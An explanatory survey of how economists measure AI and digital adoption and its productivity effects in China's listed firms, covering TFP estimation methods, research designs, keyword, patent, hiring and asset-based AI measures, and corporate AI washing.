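# AI, Digital Adoption and Productivity in China's Listed Firms and Other Emerging Markets

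## The question, the firms and the basic terms

Economists study whether firms in emerging markets produce more from the same workers, machines and materials after adopting artificial intelligence (AI) or simpler digital tools. They also study whether these firms innovate more, and which firms see these gains. "Emerging markets" is a loose label for mostly middle-income economies such as China, India and Brazil. The evidence so far varies widely in quality, and much of it comes from an unusual group, the companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges. Most studies of these companies use data that end between 2022 and 2024, before AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) spread.

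Digital adoption means a firm's use of digital tools, such as internet access, business software, cloud services or online payment. AI adoption is narrower and has no standard measure. Some researchers count AI words in annual reports and others count AI-related job advertisements, so a result is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the study used.

Firms have often invested heavily in AI and gained little from it, which Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) describe as an "AI productivity paradox" in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*. They cite work on US census data that found a 2% productivity loss after firms adopted AI. Several of the terms below are used largely to explain how this can happen even when the technology works.

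### Productivity, and why it may fall first

Labour productivity, which is output or revenue per worker, is easy to compute but can be misleading. A hypothetical factory with 200 workers makes aluminium castings and earns 100 million yuan a year, or 500,000 yuan per worker. It installs cameras and an AI model that finds cracks, lays off 20 inspectors, and sells as much as before. Revenue per worker rises 11%, to about 556,000 yuan. But the factory also bought cameras and servers, so it may only have replaced spending on wages with spending on equipment.

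Total factor productivity (TFP) takes the equipment into account. It is the part of a firm's output that its measured capital, labour and materials do not account for. For small changes, roughly:

change in TFP = change in output − (0.3 × change in labour) − (0.2 × change in capital) − (0.5 × change in materials)

Suppose labour fell by 10%, the new equipment raised capital by 15%, and output and materials stayed the same. Labour productivity would rise by 11%. To calculate TFP, each input is weighted by how much it contributes to output. Economists have to estimate these weights from the records of many firms, but this example uses invented weights of 0.3 for labour and 0.2 for capital. The labour saved (0.3 × 10) and the capital added (0.2 × 15) cancel out, so TFP does not change. Company accounts record revenue rather than the number of castings, so a firm that merely raises its prices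 looks more productive on both measures.

Economists class AI, like electricity and the computer before it, as a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use but that raises productivity only after firms reorganise around it. Suppose a factory adopts AI to inspect its castings. In the first year, engineers photograph and label thousands of defective castings, while inspectors keep checking by eye in case the model misses something. Their wages are recorded as costs, but the trained model and the staff's knowledge of when to overrule it are not recorded as output, so measured productivity falls. It rises later, as the factory benefits from this unrecorded investment.

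That fall and later rise is called the productivity J-curve. A study whose data stop two years after adoption may capture only the fall, but enthusiasts can also explain away any disappointing estimate by saying the fall has not ended yet. Testing for a J-curve therefore requires data that run long enough for the rise to appear.

Two things are complements when having more of one raises the return to the other; the name for this is complementarity. The inspection model is worth more to a factory that already keeps digital records of every casting. Earlier research on information technology, as Zeng and colleagues recount it, found complements inside the firm, such as retrained staff and decentralised decisions, and in the region, such as internet bandwidth. They argue that AI depends more on the state of a firm's technical field. Their measure of this is domain AI readiness: how often the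 technical fields in which a firm patents appear together with AI in patents. To test for complementarity they add a product term to a regression:

next year's productivity = a + b₁ × AI + b₂ × readiness + b₃ × (AI × readiness) + other factors

A positive b₃ means that AI is associated with larger gains where readiness is higher. In their data on listed firms for 2016 to 2022, b₃ was positive.

### Why listed firms, and how unusual they are

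An A-share listed firm is a mainland Chinese company whose yuan-denominated shares trade in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing. Researchers favour these firms because each must publish an annual report with audited accounts and a discussion of the business by its managers. Patent filings are also public, and commercial vendors compile both into tables that researchers can join by company and year. Zeng and colleagues combined accounts from a database called CSMAR with more than 50 million patent applications from Incopat and 190 million online job advertisements from RESSET. Their final sample had over 3,000 companies. Building the same table for unlisted firms is far harder, since most of them never publish accounts. However, managers write annual reports partly to impress investors, so they may claim more AI activity than their company has, a practice called AI washing.

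Listed firms are a tiny share of China's businesses. Their trade body, the China Association for Public Companies, counted 5,583 on 31 October 2026, with 2,321 in Shanghai, 2,908 in Shenzhen and 354 in Beijing (沙, 2026, *中上协：截至10月底境内股票市场共有上市公司5583家*). Six of them have only B-shares, which trade in foreign currency, and the rest have A-shares. Outside farming, the National Bureau of Statistics of China counted 29.8 million enterprises at the end of 2023, plus 88 million self-employed units, about half of them in wholesale and retail (*Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)*, 2024).

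The median listed company has more than a hundred times the revenue of the average Chinese enterprise. The median A-share company had revenue of about 1.83 billion yuan in 2025, according to 郑 (2026), in *“含科量”提升 硬科技锻强新质生产力*. The average enterprise had about 15 million yuan in 2023, calculated by dividing the census total for business revenue by the number of enterprises. Very large firms pull that average up, so a typical enterprise is smaller still.

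Listed firms also differ greatly in size. In the first half of 2026, the companies in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large stocks, earned 59% of all listed companies' revenue and 78% of their profit, according to 上海证券报's *中上协发布境内上市公司半年度经营业绩报告 营收净利增速回升 创新投入持续加码* (2026). A regression normally gives every company equal weight, so its average describes a mid-sized listed company and could miss what is happening at the large firms that earn most of the revenue and profit.

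The state controls 27% of listed companies and private owners control 63%, according to end-of-August figures in 中国网's *前8月中国境内民营上市公司新增49家* (2026). The state's share of firms is much smaller in the wider economy, where private enterprises and individual businesses made up 96.76% of all registered business entities in May 2025, according to Xinhua's *China sees increasing number of private sector entities* (2025). Ownership matters for AI adoption because a state-controlled company may buy AI as much to satisfy a government plan as to cut costs.

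Listed firms can also raise money in ways that a family workshop cannot. In the first half of 2026, the Shanghai exchange accepted 68 applications from companies already listed there to raise more funds, for a planned total of 127.2 billion yuan, according to 人民日报's *从上市公司半年报看向新向优向好（财经深一度）* (2026). The average was nearly 1.9 billion yuan per application. An unlisted firm that would profit from AI may lack the cash to adopt it, and a sample of listed firms will rarely show that.

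For innovation, listed firms are a better guide to Chinese companies as a whole. A-share firms accounted for more than half of all corporate research and development (R&D) spending in China in 2024 and held nearly a third of the country's patents, according to figures published by the State Council of China. Much of this R&D is concentrated in a few parts of the market. Listed companies as a whole spent 2.24% of revenue on R&D in the first half of 2026. The Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) put the share at nearly 13% for its STAR Market, a board for technology companies, where almost 30% of employees worked in R&D at the end of 2025.

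### Reasons to expect more, or less, in emerging markets

A firm far from the technical frontier, meaning the best practice anywhere in the world, has more waste to remove. If 8% of the hypothetical factory's castings are cracked, AI inspection can save more there than at a German competitor where 1% are. The factory can also rent a model that somebody else developed instead of paying to develop its own.

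Low wages weaken the case for AI inspection, because human inspectors cost little to keep. The case is also weaker where a firm lacks someone to retrain the model when the alloy changes, a manager who acts on the defect statistics, or reliable power and internet. Small firms struggle most with the fixed cost. The average industrial enterprise in China had about 27 workers at the end of 2023, calculated from totals in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024). A system that costs 500,000 yuan to set up comes to 2,500 yuan per worker in a factory of 200, and about 18,500 yuan per worker in a factory of 27.

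How soon a firm can benefit from a digital tool depends a good deal on how ready-made the tool is. A payment app works on the day a shopkeeper installs it, while AI inspection needs pictures of the factory's own defects. Zeng and colleagues draw a similar contrast within retail: shops rolled out stock-keeping and till systems quickly, but recommendation models needed years of accumulated data. Gains from online payment are therefore weak evidence about gains from AI, even in the same country. Listed Chinese companies are also an imperfect stand-in for emerging-market firms, because they have capital and engineers and so escape many of the handicaps that might hold AI back elsewhere.

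### One factory, four research designs

Suppose the casting factory installs its AI inspection at the start of 2021, and its revenue per worker is 12% higher in 2022 than in 2020. How much of that increase did the AI cause? Comparing it with factories that have no AI would not answer this, because well-run factories probably adopt AI first and would have higher revenue per worker even without it.

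A fixed-effects regression compares each firm with itself over time, after removing changes common to all firms. In its simplest form:

productivity of firm i in year t = αᵢ + λₜ + b × AIᵢₜ + error

The term αᵢ absorbs everything about the factory that stays constant, such as its location or a long tradition of good management, and λₜ absorbs whatever happened to all firms in a given year. If revenue per worker rose by 5% everywhere between 2020 and 2022, 7 points of the factory's increase remain, and b is in effect an average of such remainders. The design relies on the strong assumption that nothing else affecting productivity changed in the factory along with the AI. This would fail if, for example, a new director bought the cameras and also renegotiated the supply contracts, or if a good year supplied the cash for the cameras.

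Listed firms pose an additional measurement problem because some of them sell AI. According to 郑, revenue at 54 listed suppliers of AI computing grew by an average of 27.6% in 2025, compared with 8.4% for A-share companies generally. These suppliers mention AI often in their annual reports, and their revenue per worker rises sharply because other firms are buying their products. Researchers who don't control for industry trends will mistake this increase for an effect of using AI.

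Difference-in-differences needs an event that affects some firms but not others. The researcher compares the change in the affected (treated) group with the change in the untreated group over the same period. Say the factory's city starts to subsidise AI inspection in 2021 and the neighbouring city does not. If revenue per worker rises over two years by 12% in the first city and 5% in the second, the estimated effect is 7 percentage points. This assumes that both cities would have moved in parallel without the subsidy. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check earlier years for a pre-trend, a difference in movement between the groups before treatment. If revenue per worker was already growing 3 points a year faster in the subsidised city, about 6 of the 7 points would have occurred without the subsidy.

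Similar trends in the two groups before 2021 support the comparison but do not prove it valid, because a city may time its subsidy knowing that a new motorway is about to open. The subsidy must also leave the untreated group unaffected. If subsidised factories win orders from their neighbours, the neighbours' revenue falls and the gap between the groups overstates the gain. When cities join a programme in different years, the standard regression partly compares late joiners with early ones, which distorts the result if the effect grows over time.

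An instrumental variable is an outside influence on adoption that the researcher assumes affects the outcome only through adoption. Suppose 30% of factories adopt AI inspection in provinces with a subsidy and 10% in provinces without one, and average productivity is 1% higher in the provinces with a subsidy. If the subsidy raises productivity only by getting factories to adopt, the 1% must come from the extra 20% of factories, so adoption raises their productivity by an average of 1% ÷ 0.20 = 5%. This estimate applies to factories that adopted because of the subsidy, which may gain more or less than those that would have adopted without it.

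The division is also the method's weakness because it magnifies bias. If subsidising provinces also build better roads, and the roads alone raise productivity by half a percent, the division turns that into 2.5 points of spurious AI effect. Zeng and colleagues used the number of AI policies in force in a firm's province as their instrument. To check it, they tested whether the policies also predicted productivity at companies with no AI hiring or no AI assets, and they report that the results support the instrument. The check is reassuring about roads, which would help all firms, but less so about cheap land or credit that a province reserves for firms it regards as high-tech.

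In a randomised trial, a researcher might take 200 factories that want AI inspection and draw lots to decide which 100 get it now and which 100 wait. Random assignment spreads good directors and lucky contracts across both groups, so a difference in later productivity that is too large for chance must come from the inspection system. The researcher doesn't have to guess why firms adopted it. She still has to assume that the waiting factories do not lose business to the others or buy the system themselves, and that factories do not drop out of one group more than the other. The result may not hold for firms that never volunteered.

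Trials also need large samples. If productivity growth varies between factories with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the difference in average growth between two groups of 100 factories has a standard error of 40 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or about 5.7 points. An estimated effect would have to reach roughly 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual level. There are only a few thousand listed companies, and few of them would let a lottery decide how they invest. Economists have mostly run their trials on small firms and online sellers, where participants are plentiful and the tools are cheap.

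## How studies measure productivity and AI use from company records

Company records contain no ready-made measures of productivity or AI use, so researchers who run regressions on listed firms construct both from accounts, annual reports, patents and job advertisements. How they construct these measures can change the results.

### TFP as a residual

Economists start from a production function, an equation that links a firm's output to its inputs. In the most common version, output equals A × Kᵃ × Lᵇ × Mᶜ, where K is capital, L is labour, M is materials and A is TFP. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

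ln(output) = a × ln(K) + b × ln(L) + c × ln(M) + ln(A)

The exponents a, b and c are the weights on each input. If a is 0.1, raising capital by 1% and changing nothing else raises output by 0.1%. After estimating the weights, a researcher calculates ln(A) as the residual, the part of log output that the weighted inputs don't explain.

Suppose the weights are 0.1 for capital, 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for materials. Over a year the casting factory's sales rise by 10%, its capital by 20% and its materials by 8%, while its workforce stays the same:

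TFP growth = 10 − (0.1 × 20) − (0.2 × 0) − (0.7 × 8) = 2.4%

Sales per worker rose by the full 10%, but about three-quarters of that came from extra equipment and extra metal.

Studies of listed companies usually measure output by revenue, capital by the book value of fixed assets, and labour by the number of employees. Accounts rarely show materials as a single item, so researchers commonly estimate them by adding operating costs and overheads, then subtracting wages and depreciation. Zeng and colleagues measure labour productivity by dividing a year's main business revenue by the number of employees at the end of that year, but this headcount can mislead. A company that buys a competitor in December takes on all of its workers but only a few weeks of its revenue, so the buyer's labour productivity appears to fall. If a company moves staff to an outside labour agency, its revenue per worker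 can jump even though the same people are doing the same work.

### Why ordinary regression misjudges the weights

Regressing log output on log inputs across thousands of firms gives biased estimates of the weights, because managers choose their inputs knowing things that the researcher cannot see. Suppose a factory hires a new furnace master and fewer castings spoil. The manager notices, accepts more orders and buys more alloy. Output rises because of both the alloy and the furnace master, but the data include only the alloy, so the estimated weight on materials is too high.

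The estimated weight on capital tends to be too low. A plant takes years to build, so firms hardly adjust their capital when conditions improve in a given year, but they can quickly buy more materials. The estimates therefore attribute to materials some of the output that capital produced. Closures also lower the estimated weight, because a firm with a large plant can survive a bad year that would force a firm with a small one to close. The large plants that remain in the data therefore include more unproductive ones.

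These errors overstate AI's effect on productivity, because firms that adopt AI also buy equipment. If the regression gave capital a weight of 0.05 and materials 0.75, the factory's estimated TFP growth would be 3.0% instead of 2.4%, and a researcher might attribute the extra 0.6 percentage points to the inspection system.

Fixed effects remove only the part of a firm's productivity that stays constant, so they don't account for changes such as a furnace master joining partway through the study period. For this reason, He Xiaogang and Guo Xiaobin (2026), in *人工智能技术创新与企业全要素生产率*, reject both ordinary regression and fixed effects and use two methods that economists developed to address the problem.

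Olley and Pakes published theirs in 1996, in a study of telecommunications equipment makers. The researcher cannot see productivity but can see investment, and among firms with equal capital, those that invest more are probably the more productive. The method has four steps:

1. Assume that a firm's investment depends only on its capital and its current productivity, and rises with productivity. Investment and capital together then determine productivity: ln(A) = h(investment, capital), where h is an unknown curve.
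2. Put h in place of ln(A) and regress log output on labour, materials and a flexible curve in investment and capital. This gives the weights on labour and materials. It cannot yet give the weight on capital, because capital also appears inside the curve.
3. Try out a weight for capital. This implies a productivity figure for every firm in every year. Predict each figure from the same firm's figure a year earlier, and treat the remainder as news that arrived during the year.
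4. Adjust the trial weight until the news is uncorrelated with capital. Last year's investment decisions fixed this year's capital, so capital cannot have responded to this year's news.

Olley and Pakes also estimate each firm's chance of survival and add it to the third step, which corrects for the closures.

Many firms invest nothing in a given year. The first step fails for them because zero investment doesn't show how unproductive a firm is. Levinsohn and Petrin (2003) therefore replaced investment with purchases of materials, which almost every firm makes every year. If two foundries have the same furnaces, the one that buys more alloy is presumably more productive. The curve now includes materials as well as capital, so the last two steps have to find both weights. For materials, the method uses the previous year's purchases, which were also made before the news.

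The second step cannot estimate labour's weight if managers set headcount by looking at the same capital and productivity, because capital and materials then already predict labour and leave it no independent variation. Wooldridge (2009) avoids this problem by estimating all the weights at once, choosing those that come closest to satisfying several "uncorrelated with the news" conditions. His method can use last year's headcount to estimate the labour weight. Zeng and colleagues chose this method partly because its margins of error remain valid when a firm's errors persist from year to year.

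All three methods assume that productivity is the only hidden influence on investment or purchasing. A foundry with an unusually cheap alloy supplier would order more and wrongly look productive. AI adoption can also bias the estimates, because the third step predicts productivity from past productivity alone. If a firm buys AI and cameras together, the later gain from the AI is treated as an unexpected change in productivity that is correlated with capital. The estimated weight on capital is then too high, and part of the AI's effect is wrongly attributed to the cameras. De Loecker raised the same objection to studies of exporting in 2013. He proposed including the exporting decision in the prediction, and a researcher could do the same with AI adoption.

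The estimated level of TFP depends heavily on the method. He and Guo applied two methods to the same 30,379 company-year observations from 2010 to 2022. Log TFP averaged 6.72 with the Olley-Pakes method and 8.37 with the Levinsohn-Petrin method. Taken literally, the second figure would make the same companies about five times as productive. The level therefore means little, and only comparisons within one method are informative. Because the measure is a logarithm, a difference of 0.05 between two firms means a productivity gap of about 5% under either method.

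### Revenue is not output

The residual still includes the effect of a firm's prices, even with better weights, because revenue is price times quantity. Researchers usually divide revenue by an industry price index, which removes the industry's average inflation. But a firm whose prices rise faster than its competitors' still appears to have become more efficient.

A company might charge more because it has bought out a rival, or because AI helps it identify customers who will tolerate a higher price. This benefits its shareholders but doesn't increase the number of castings it makes. It might also charge more because its castings now have fewer hidden cracks, which is a real improvement, but researchers cannot separate the two cases using revenue alone. Revenue can also understate a productivity gain. If AI allows the factory to make 10% more castings from the same inputs, and it cuts its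 prices by 6% to sell them, revenue and measured TFP grow by only 3.4% because the rest of the gain goes to customers through lower prices.

Market power also distorts the estimated weights. A firm that doubles all its inputs may double its output, but its revenue will less than double if it has to lower its prices to sell the extra output. The estimated weights are then too low, so the residual overstates the productivity of expanding firms.

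Some subsidies also raise measured productivity without making a firm more efficient. Chinese accounting rules keep most government grants out of revenue, but a payment that forms part of a product's price counts as revenue, as with the subsidies that carmakers received for each electric vehicle. Discounted inputs have a similar effect. If a city's electricity discount cuts the factory's materials bill (which normally includes energy) by 2%, measured TFP rises by 1.4%, although the factory uses as much power as before. Zeng and colleagues note that many local governments in China have offered cash and tax reductions to firms that adopt AI, so firms may well start receiving support around the time they adopt it.

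### What it means for a firm to "use AI"

Unlike productivity, AI use has no agreed definition. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, points out that datasets differ in whether they capture the invention of AI or its use, in-house work or purchases, and real activity or investors' beliefs. These differences alone can lead studies to different conclusions. Survey results also depend on the question asked. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites US figures in which 7% of firms reported using AI to produce goods or services, but 17% reported using it in any business function.

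Castellacci reviewed 44 firm-level studies from several countries and found that only four recorded what firms used AI for. A single company may buy a chatbot, build its own demand forecasts and rent an inspection model. Any firm-level measure combines these into one number, usually without showing which of them matters.

### Words in annual reports

Many studies of Chinese listed firms count AI words in annual reports. Zhu, Chen and Zhang, in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Income Share*, describe the procedure in detail. They collected 45,100 annual reports from Shanghai and Shenzhen companies for 2008 to 2022 and kept only the section called "Management Discussion and Analysis", in which managers describe the business and its plans. This leaves out the financial statements and audit opinions. They then took 221 AI terms from a classification of digital technologies that China's patent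 office issued in 2023. Written Chinese has no spaces, so they used a program called jieba to divide the text into words, after loading the 221 terms so that it would not cut them in half. Finally, they counted the terms in each report and computed:

AI use = ln(number of AI terms + 1)

Adding 1 is necessary because zero has no logarithm. Taking the logarithm keeps a few reports with many AI terms from dominating the regression, but it also gives the first mention a lot of weight. Going from no mentions to one adds 0.69 to the score, as much as going from 49 to 99. The average score in Zhu and colleagues' final sample was 0.92, equivalent to about one and a half mentions, so many companies' scores depend on whether the report's writer happened to use a term such as "machine learning" once or twice.

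Other researchers use software to expand a few seed words into a dictionary. They train a small neural network to predict words from their neighbours, which gives words used in similar contexts similar numerical codes. They then add the words whose codes are closest to those of the seed words. *Artificial Intelligence and the Emergence of New Quality Productive Forces* (2025) describes such a procedure for its productivity index, in which the researchers keep words with a similarity of at least 0.8 to a seed word and then remove irrelevant ones by hand. *人工智能技术应用、劳动力技能结构优化与企业数智化创新* uses a neural network to generate an AI dictionary for listed manufacturers from 2015 to 2024.

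Two studies draw on a 2024 article by Yao Jiaquan and colleagues in the Chinese journal *Management World*. The study by He and Guo uses its keyword method to check their own, and the 2025 study of new quality productive forces cites it as a model for measuring AI through patents. Zeng and colleagues combine Tang and Xu's published vocabulary with the list that the data vendor CSMAR maintains.

Results from different dictionaries are not interchangeable, even when their measures have similar names. Zhong, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Influence of artificial intelligence applications on total factor productivity of enterprises*, derive a measure of "AI applications" from annual reports. Huang and Wei (2022), in *Impact of Intelligent Development on the Total Factor Productivity of Firms*, build an index of "intelligent development" from the text of listed manufacturers' reports from 2009 to 2019.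 A broad term such as "algorithm" or "cloud" would include many firms with ordinary software. A narrow list drawn up in 2023 may miss the names companies used for similar tools in 2008.

Keyword counts miss a firm that uses AI without mentioning it. The casting factory might write only that it "upgraded quality control", or its AI might come inside a machine with a brand name. The method also counts a sentence about a competitor's AI, a plan for next year or a general remark on the industry as use. Some managers also exaggerate on purpose. Suppliers of AI score highest. Longer reports tend to contain more keywords, so some researchers divide the keyword count by the total number of words.

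### AI patents

*Artificial Intelligence and the Emergence of New Quality Productive Forces* measures AI by a company's patents, which are harder to produce than written statements about AI. The measure is the logarithm of one plus the company's number of AI patent applications, identified by keywords in their titles and abstracts. It counts only invention patents because the utility-model and design patents that China also issues usually involve less of a technical advance. It uses applications instead of grants because applications depend less on the patent examiner.

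Keywords are a poor way to identify AI patents, as He and Guo illustrate. One abstract describes a seabed pipeline terminal with a cover that protects it from collisions with underwater robots, and the word "robot" is enough for it to be counted as AI. Another patent measures people's height by detecting their faces in video, which is computer vision, but it contains none of the usual keywords. Official patent classes also misclassify some patents. For example, a method for storing files on a flash drive falls into a class that includes AI.

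He and Guo used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that represents a text as numbers reflecting its meaning in context. They drew 10,000 patents at random from 2002 to 2022 and labelled each by hand as AI or not, consulting ChatGPT-4 on unclear cases. They then trained a classifier on BERT's output for 9,000 of the patents and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier was right 92–95% of the time, compared with about 85% for a keyword dictionary.

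Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a classifier when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patents concern AI, and a classifier correctly labels 94% of the AI patents and 94% of the others. It finds 47 of the 50 AI patents but also wrongly flags 57 of the other 950, so more than half of the patents it labels as AI are not about AI. *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents* finds substantial limitations in widely used methods. Its own models substantially outperform existing ones, including those of the US patent office.

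Some researchers also weight the patents. *CSMAR数智科研*, a slide deck by 杨 from the data vendor, describes a study that scores each patent by how central its technical field is to the worldwide network of AI knowledge. A patent in the machine-learning class G06N20/00 adds 0.028 to the company's score. The study carries forward the previous year's score, less 30%, because AI knowledge goes out of date.

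The larger problem is that patent data show only firms that develop AI, as Castellacci observes. The casting factory, which rents its inspection model, would score zero. Patents also miss inventions that firms keep secret or protect as software copyright, and they partly reflect general research strength, so a regression should at least control for a firm's other patents. Whether a firm develops or buys AI may matter a great deal. In French evidence that Castellacci cites, firms that developed AI still had a productivity advantage after corrections for which firms choose AI, but firms that bought it did not.

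Patent counts are also extremely uneven. Companies in He and Guo's sample averaged 2.4 AI patents a year, with a maximum of 1,726. The sample excludes software and information-service companies, which removes many sellers of AI, but a manufacturer of smart cameras would remain.

### Job advertisements and assets

Firms that want to build or run AI have to find people who can do it, so Zeng and colleagues measured AI use by the share of a firm's job advertisements that were AI-related. They gathered advertisements from more than 500 recruitment websites and searched them for a list of AI skills in Chinese and English. They classed an advertisement as AI-related if any skill on the list appeared in its title or description.

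A measure based on job postings picks up companies that use AI without patenting it, provided they recruit for it. It misses companies that retrain their own engineers, hire through personal contacts or rely entirely on a supplier. It also counts a vacancy as a worker, even if the post stays empty. Babina, Fedyk, He and colleagues (2024) had job histories for 535 million people worldwide as well as 180 million vacancies, so they could look at the workers firms actually employed.

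The share of a firm's vacancies that involve AI can be misleading when the firm advertises few jobs. A company with two vacancies, one of them for a data scientist, scores 50%, while a company with 1,000 vacancies, 20 of them for AI specialists, scores 2%. Stock phrases such as "knowledge of AI an advantage" in an advertisement for a sales manager also cause errors.

Asset records come closer to showing what a firm has bought. The notes to a company's accounts list fixed assets, such as machinery, and intangible assets, such as software. CSMAR searches these items for AI keywords and adds up the value of those that match, and Zeng and colleagues use the logarithm of the total. Another measure in 杨's list searches the notes on construction in progress, which also gives the date an AI project began.

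But the adoption date depends on which company records the researcher uses. In 杨's example, Tianqiao Crane (天桥起重) reported AI among its construction projects in 2008 and among its intangible assets in 2010, so either year could count as its year of adoption. The AI it reported in 2008 may also have been closer to conventional automation than to the machine learning of the 2020s.

Measures based on asset values miss AI that a firm rents, because a cloud subscription is recorded as an expense. This omission is likely to grow as more firms rent models instead of building them. These measures also miss AI inside a machine recorded as a "production line", but they may count an office building because it has an "intelligent" lighting system.

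### Robots assigned by formula

The International Federation of Robotics publishes robot numbers by industry, not by company. Researchers therefore allocate them to firms using the share of each firm's employees who work in production:

robot exposure of a firm = (firm's production-staff share ÷ median production-staff share) × (robots in its industry ÷ workers in its industry)

Yang describes a weighting that uses the median across all listed companies. Liu Weilin and Li Xuejia use robot exposure to measure AI application among A-share manufacturers from 2011 to 2019 in *人工智能应用如何推动中国制造企业技术创新“增量提质”*.

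In an industry with 20 robots per 1,000 workers and a median production-staff share of 50%, a firm that does everything by hand and has 80% of its employees in production gets (80/50) × 20 = 32 robots per 1,000 workers. A highly automated competitor with 25% in production gets 10. The formula can therefore rank the two firms in the wrong order. It is better understood as a measure of how much work robots could take over than of how many robots a firm has. Researchers commonly fix the staff share at its value in an early year. All change in the measure over time then comes from the industry's robot density, so the effects of other changes in the industry can be mistaken for effects of robots.

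A robot does not necessarily use AI, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed sequence of movements. Zhu and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that robot counts understate AI because industries increasingly rely on algorithms without any physical robot. A bank or retailer, for example, could rely heavily on AI and own no robots.

### Composite indices

Since each measure has gaps, some researchers combine several. Zeng and colleagues standardise their word counts, AI assets and job-advertisement shares (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation), then add them up. They leave out patents because their separate measure of domain AI readiness already uses them. Companies that are very different for a study of productivity can get the same score. For example, a company two standard deviations above average in AI words and average in the other two measures scores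 the same as one that is average in AI words and one standard deviation above average in both hiring and assets.

Another approach is to let the data set the weights. The entropy method, which 杨 lists among the current options, gives more weight to indicators that are unevenly spread across firms. If pᵢ is firm i's share of the total for an indicator and n is the number of firms:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ) ÷ ln(n)

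An indicator's weight is proportional to 1 − entropy. If all firms are equal on an indicator, its entropy is 1 and it gets no weight, while an indicator that a few firms dominate gets a large weight. The weights therefore reflect how unevenly an indicator is spread across firms, which is not the same as its relevance. He and Guo apply the method to an index of "new quality productive forces", an official Chinese term for innovation-led production. In this index, words about intelligent technology receive a weight of 0.130, five times the 0.026 given to digital assets.

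Indices can also overlap with the variables researchers compare them to. The 2025 study with the same phrase in its title relates AI patents to an index built from words in annual reports, and the index's seed words include "artificial intelligence". A company that patents AI and writes about it would score highly on both measures, even if it produced no more than before. He and Guo remove the two components that overlap most when they test whether AI patents raise their index, and report that the result holds.

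### How random error shrinks an estimate

Many of these mistakes are close to random. For example, one manager writes "machine vision" and another writes "camera system" for the same equipment. These errors do not cancel out in a large sample, because they mix users and non-users together.

Suppose 100 of 200 foundries use AI and are 10% more productive as a result, but a measure of AI use misclassifies 20 users and 20 non-users. The 100 foundries labelled as users include 80 real users, so their average gain is 8%. The 100 labelled as non-users include 20 real users, so their average gain is 2%. The measured difference is therefore 6 percentage points instead of 10. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

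For a measure on a continuous scale, with errors unrelated to anything else, the expected result is:

estimated effect = true effect × variance of true AI use ÷ (variance of true AI use + variance of error)

Fixed effects usually make this worse. Suppose lasting differences in AI use between firms have a variance of 0.8, and changes within firms have a variance of 0.2. Measurement error, which is independent from year to year, also has a variance of 0.2. If the true effect is 4%, a comparison between firms gives 4 × 1.0 ÷ 1.2, or about 3.3%. Comparing each firm with itself removes the lasting differences but keeps the error, and gives 4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 2%. A small fixed-effects estimate may therefore reflect poor measurement as much as a small true effect. Random error in TFP does less harm, since it widens the margin of error without pulling the estimate towards zero.

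The best argument for composite indices is that averaging several measures reduces the bias from measurement error. If three measures capture the same thing and each contains as much independent noise as signal, using one alone yields half the true effect, while using their average yields three-quarters. An instrumental variable can in principle remove this bias entirely, as long as it is unrelated to the errors.

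When Zeng and colleagues used provincial AI policies as an instrument, their coefficients grew to about 10 to 20 times the ordinary regression estimates, and they concluded that the real effects are larger than the ordinary regressions suggest. Random measurement error could explain some of that increase, but to explain all of it, noise would have to make up roughly 90–95% of the variation in their index, which is hard to believe of an index with three components. It seems more likely that the policies also affected productivity in other ways, or that the firms that responded to them had unusually large gains.

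The shrinkage formula fails when errors in measuring AI use are correlated with company performance. After a good year, a company may write a longer, more ambitious report that mentions AI more often, and may advertise more jobs of every kind. Its AI score then rises because its productivity rose, and the estimated effect of AI on productivity can be too high instead of too low.

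## Whether what companies say about AI matches what they do

Companies' reasons for exaggerating their use of AI are mostly financial and are strongest at particular times, such as just before a share issue. The errors this exaggeration causes in counts of AI-related words are therefore unlikely to be random.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Talking about AI can raise a company's share price for long enough that the company could sell new shares before the price falls. Li, in *AI Washing*, studied 721 American companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to 2024. A one-standard-deviation increase in talk about AI plans on an earnings call was followed by an extra 0.2% gain in the company's shares over three days, which turned into a loss of 1.9% within a year. On calls held within a week of a share issue, companies talked about AI much more without hiring more AI staff, and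 their shares responded to the talk about seven times as strongly as at other times.

Chinese evidence on digital technology in general is similar. 黄, 杜 and colleagues (2025), in *“多言寡行”的数字化转型披露能否被投资者识别？*, used A-share data from 2006 to 2021 and found that companies whose reports claimed more than their digital spending supported were overvalued relative to their fundamentals. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Digital Transformation Information Disclosure Symbolic or Substantive*, point to controlling shareholders who have borrowed against their shares and so have a reason to keep the price up. If it falls, the lender can demand more collateral, and the shareholder may lose control of the company.

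Lenders also reward real digital investment. *The Financing Value of Corporate Digital Transformation* estimates that each additional 10 million yuan invested lowers a company's borrowing cost by about 0.3 percentage points on average. A bank that cannot tell a real project from one that is only described well may offer both companies the lower rate. Officials who award innovation subsidies also have trouble telling them apart.

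Other companies say too little. A manufacturer may hide a useful system from its competitors, or think it too ordinary to mention.

### What Chinese regulators have done

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) can fine listed companies for misleading statements, and it has recently done so over fashionable technologies. In March 2026 its Jiangsu office fined Shuangliang Eco-Energy Systems 13 million yuan for misleading statements about commercial aerospace (Shi, 2026, *Strict curbs on misleading info to guard investors*). That is about 0.7% of the median A-share company's annual revenue. A month earlier the Shenzhen office had proposed fines totalling 7.5 million yuan on YHLO and its executives for exaggerating a partnership in brain-computer interfaces (Wallstreetcn, 2026, *YHLO "hardly rides" the brain-computer interface hotspot*).

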